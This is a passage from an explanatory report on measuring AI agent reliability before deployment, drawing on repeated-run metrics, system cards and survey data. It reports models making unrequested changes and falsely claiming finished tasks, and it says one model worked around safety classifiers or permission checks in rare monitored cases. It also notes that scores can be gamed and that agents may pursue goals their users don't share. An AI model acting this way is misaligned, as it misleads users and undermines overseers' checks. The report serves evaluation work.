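Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a restricted pilot to production. They draw on aviation, where aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service. The requirements depend on the job, so a customer-service agent might need to meet thresholds for consistency and predictability, while an agent that writes code might face stricter limits on destructive operations. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* is firmer and says that organisations should require reliability certification as well as a capability assessment, but neither source gives numerical thresholds.

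They also recommend three kinds of repeated testing:

- Run the same task several times, to see how much the results vary.
- Change the wording and the conditions, for example by renaming data fields, reordering a tool's responses or making tools fail at a chosen rate. Benchmarks that generate new tasks from templates make this easier, and also make it harder for an agent to look up the answers.
- Repeat the tests at regular intervals after deployment, because databases, tools and documents change even when the agent doesn't.

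The third kind needs large samples. If A's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the company would lose another $40,000 on every 10,000 cases. Comparing two separate random samples of 500 cases each would detect the change a little less than half the time. Samples of about 1,500 each would detect it 90% of the time.

An agent needs to be more reliable when it acts without human review. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is usually just an annoyance because a person reviews it, but every failure of an unattended customer-service bot takes effect because its output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

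How much a review helps depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 90% of the errors made by an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, 1% of its output is still wrong, the same as for an unreviewed agent with 99% accuracy. If they catch half, 5% is still wrong. A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the answers they check.

In their post about the preprint, the researchers also advise deployers to build evaluations from their own data and to encourage staff to report incidents. They offer their twelve metrics as a starting point.

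### Objections to metrics and thresholds

Developers can game metrics, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Their robustness scores, for example, are relative to normal accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% on reworded prompts scores 0.90. If a developer lowered the agent's accuracy on the original wording to 72% too, it would score a perfect 1.00. An agent can also get a perfect calibration score by reporting its average success rate as its confidence on every task.

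A test is harder to game if it uses recent cases from the deployer's own work and counts the damage each failure would cause. The developer hasn't seen those cases, and making an agent worse on them can't reduce the damage.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use reliability tests to justify deploying an agent too early. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

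Another objection is that thresholds are arbitrary. That is true of many of them, but a company that knows its costs can calculate a limit on the error rate. Letting an agent act without review is cheaper when

error rate < cost of a review / (cost of an error × share of errors that reviewers catch)

If a review costs $5 and catches every error, the limit is 2.5% for errors that cost $200, 0.1% for errors that cost $5,000 and 0.001% for errors that cost $500,000. The Princeton researchers' bar for high-stakes autonomous work, 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, therefore corresponds to errors that cost between $5,000 and $500,000. The formula works less well for harm that money can't repair. Safety engineers set limits for such harm directly, such as the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

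A minimum for a score such as outcome consistency is harder to justify, because the score doesn't convert into a cost. An agent that failed 95% of its tasks would meet a minimum of 0.8, since it would nearly always get the same result.

Consistency can also be undesirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless, and an agent that tries different routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. That is reasonable, but users should choose the weights before the test, because someone who chooses them after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. It also helps to separate content that may vary from requirements that every run must meet. A company may want a different slogan from each run of a marketing tool but the right price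 in every slogan, so it can measure pass^k on the price alone.

### What AI developers report

Developers publish system cards, long reports on the testing of a new model, and these contain some of the figures a deployer needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, gives repeated-run results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, e-commerce and research tasks that require software tools. Each model attempted every task three times. The last two columns below are calculated from the card's figures:

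| Model | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 | Tasks with mixed results | Chance that a rerun of a failure passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 13% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 17% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 19% | 24% |

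Fable 5.1 ranks fourth of the five models on accuracy but ties for first on pass^3, because it rarely passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another. Opus 5 would be better for an operator who can recognise a success and retry, but other operators would find little difference between the two models.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because only Fable 5.1 ran with its safety classifiers switched on. The classifiers ended four of its 324 attempts, which counted as failures, and passed all or part of another 11 to an older model. Small differences in accuracy also mean little with 108 tasks.

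The classifiers also matter to deployers because they are part of the product. In Anthropic's tests of agent teams on a programming benchmark, a different model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. Settings can matter too. On another coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort because at higher effort it sometimes made small changes nobody had asked for. A deployer should therefore test the exact configuration it plans to use.

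Most of the card's headline capability scores are averages over five trials. Anthropic could calculate pass^5 from the same trials, so publishing it would improve the card with little extra work.

The card also shows how much a score depends on what counts as success. In a benchmark of legal work, Fable 5.1 met 91% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 19% of tasks. A law firm that saw only the 91% would badly underestimate how much checking the work needs. If the model failed each criterion independently 9% of the time, it would complete the median task, which has 56 criteria, without a failure less than 1% of the time, so its failures must cluster in some tasks. The gap between the two measures was smaller on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where the model earned 78% of the available credit and fully completed 42% of the tasks.

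On abstention, the card sorts responses to AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, into correct, incorrect and abstained. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, so measuring only accuracy would have shown an improvement and missed this decline.

Calibration has no section of its own. The model's successor came out on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that model's system card, which describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise with teams of scientists. This is a useful warning about how it judges research ideas, but the finding is qualitative and can't be plotted on a trend line.

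To assess severity, Anthropic scores behaviours such as reckless tool use and false claims of having finished a task, using about 4,100 automated investigations per model. The scores combine how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is, so a deployer can't calculate an expected loss from them. Anthropic's internal monitoring gives a rate, which is closer to what a deployer needs. Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million.

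OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one evaluation under hallucinations, which measures performance in cases that users had flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also from OpenAI, lists the same evaluation. Flagged cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they aren't a random sample of requests, so the failure rate on them is not the rate a typical user will see. The Astra card's headings on safety, hallucinations and alignment don't mention calibration, abstention or repeated runs, though the sections under them may include figures on these.

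The Astra card has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment, using internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Williams and colleagues tested this method on ChatGPT conversations, and the card applies it to agents' work. Such forecasts come closer to predicting failures in use than any benchmark score does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which should help forecasters after the company's repeated changes to Astra's hallucination rates.

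Outside testers have published some of these measures for Google's models. Artificial Analysis gives error and abstention figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the Princeton study covers repeated runs, calibration and harm severity for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May. But the Princeton study includes none of the models that the three companies released in the autumn, so a company choosing among those will have to do much of the testing itself.

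### Whether companies let agents act without review

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 people by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% said they already let some low-risk agents or changes go live after automated tests, without human review. Another 24% were building towards this within a year. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

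The fall may not reflect a change in companies' behaviour. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers from its readers and panel members each month, and August's group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb notes that the share also fell among people with the final say, from 88% to 61%, but these were still different people each month. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is suspiciously fast for a change in companies' actual use. Even with random sampling, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points.

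Among respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that in the previous year an AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. Passing internal tests therefore doesn't rule out such failures. The survey counted companies rather than deployments, so 61% isn't the share of tested features that fail. If each feature that passed had an independent 5% chance of causing such a failure, a company with 20 features would have a 64% chance of at least one.

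### Measures to track

The table below lists six measures for a deployer to track, each with a question that a forecaster could answer with a probability. A good question specifies the test, the date and the result that counts as yes, so that nobody can dispute the outcome. Forecasters can then be graded with the Brier score, as models are. Lower is better, and someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

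The sample sizes are rough minimums. The precision of a discrimination estimate depends on the number of failures as well as the number of tasks. With 100 failures and many more successes, the standard error is about three points near chance level. The handful of failures in a 26-task benchmark would be too few for a useful estimate. A log axis cannot show an error rate of zero, so after a test without failures, the point to plot is the upper bound of about 3/n, marked as a bound.

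In the last row, the $40,000 limit is System A's cost of errors. The $10,000 limit on any single failure is an invented figure, included because an acceptable total can still contain one very bad failure.

| Measure | Data needed | Axis | Example of a forecast question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on verified easy items | 3,000 easy items with answers checked by hand | Log-error | Will the company's model on 1 July 2027 make three or fewer errors on 3,000 new items? |
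| Error and abstention rates together | Counts of right, wrong and abstained answers to the same questions, with a stated penalty for errors | Log for errors and linear for abstentions, as two separate lines | By 1 July 2027, will any model have at least 65% accuracy and an error rate below 5% on AA-Omniscience version 1.1? |
| pass^k | At least k runs of each task, with identical settings | Log-odds, with k fixed and accuracy alongside | Will the next Claude model for which Anthropic reports Toolathlon results have a pass^3 above 80%? |
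| Discrimination | The system's confidence in each result, recorded before grading, and at least 100 failures | Linear, from 0.5 to 1 | Will the next Gemini Pro model on Princeton's dashboard average above 0.65 across the two benchmarks? |
| Horizons at 80% and above | Hundreds of tasks at each length, including short ones, with measured human times and tested scoring programs | Log of task length; or log-odds of success at a fixed length | Will the company's agent on 1 July 2027 complete at least 990 of 1,000 new 15-minute tasks? |
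| Severity-weighted failures | The cost of every failure in use, and the number of runs | Log of cost per 10,000 runs, with the worst failures counted separately | Will failures in the next 10,000 cases cost less than $40,000 in total, with none above $10,000? |
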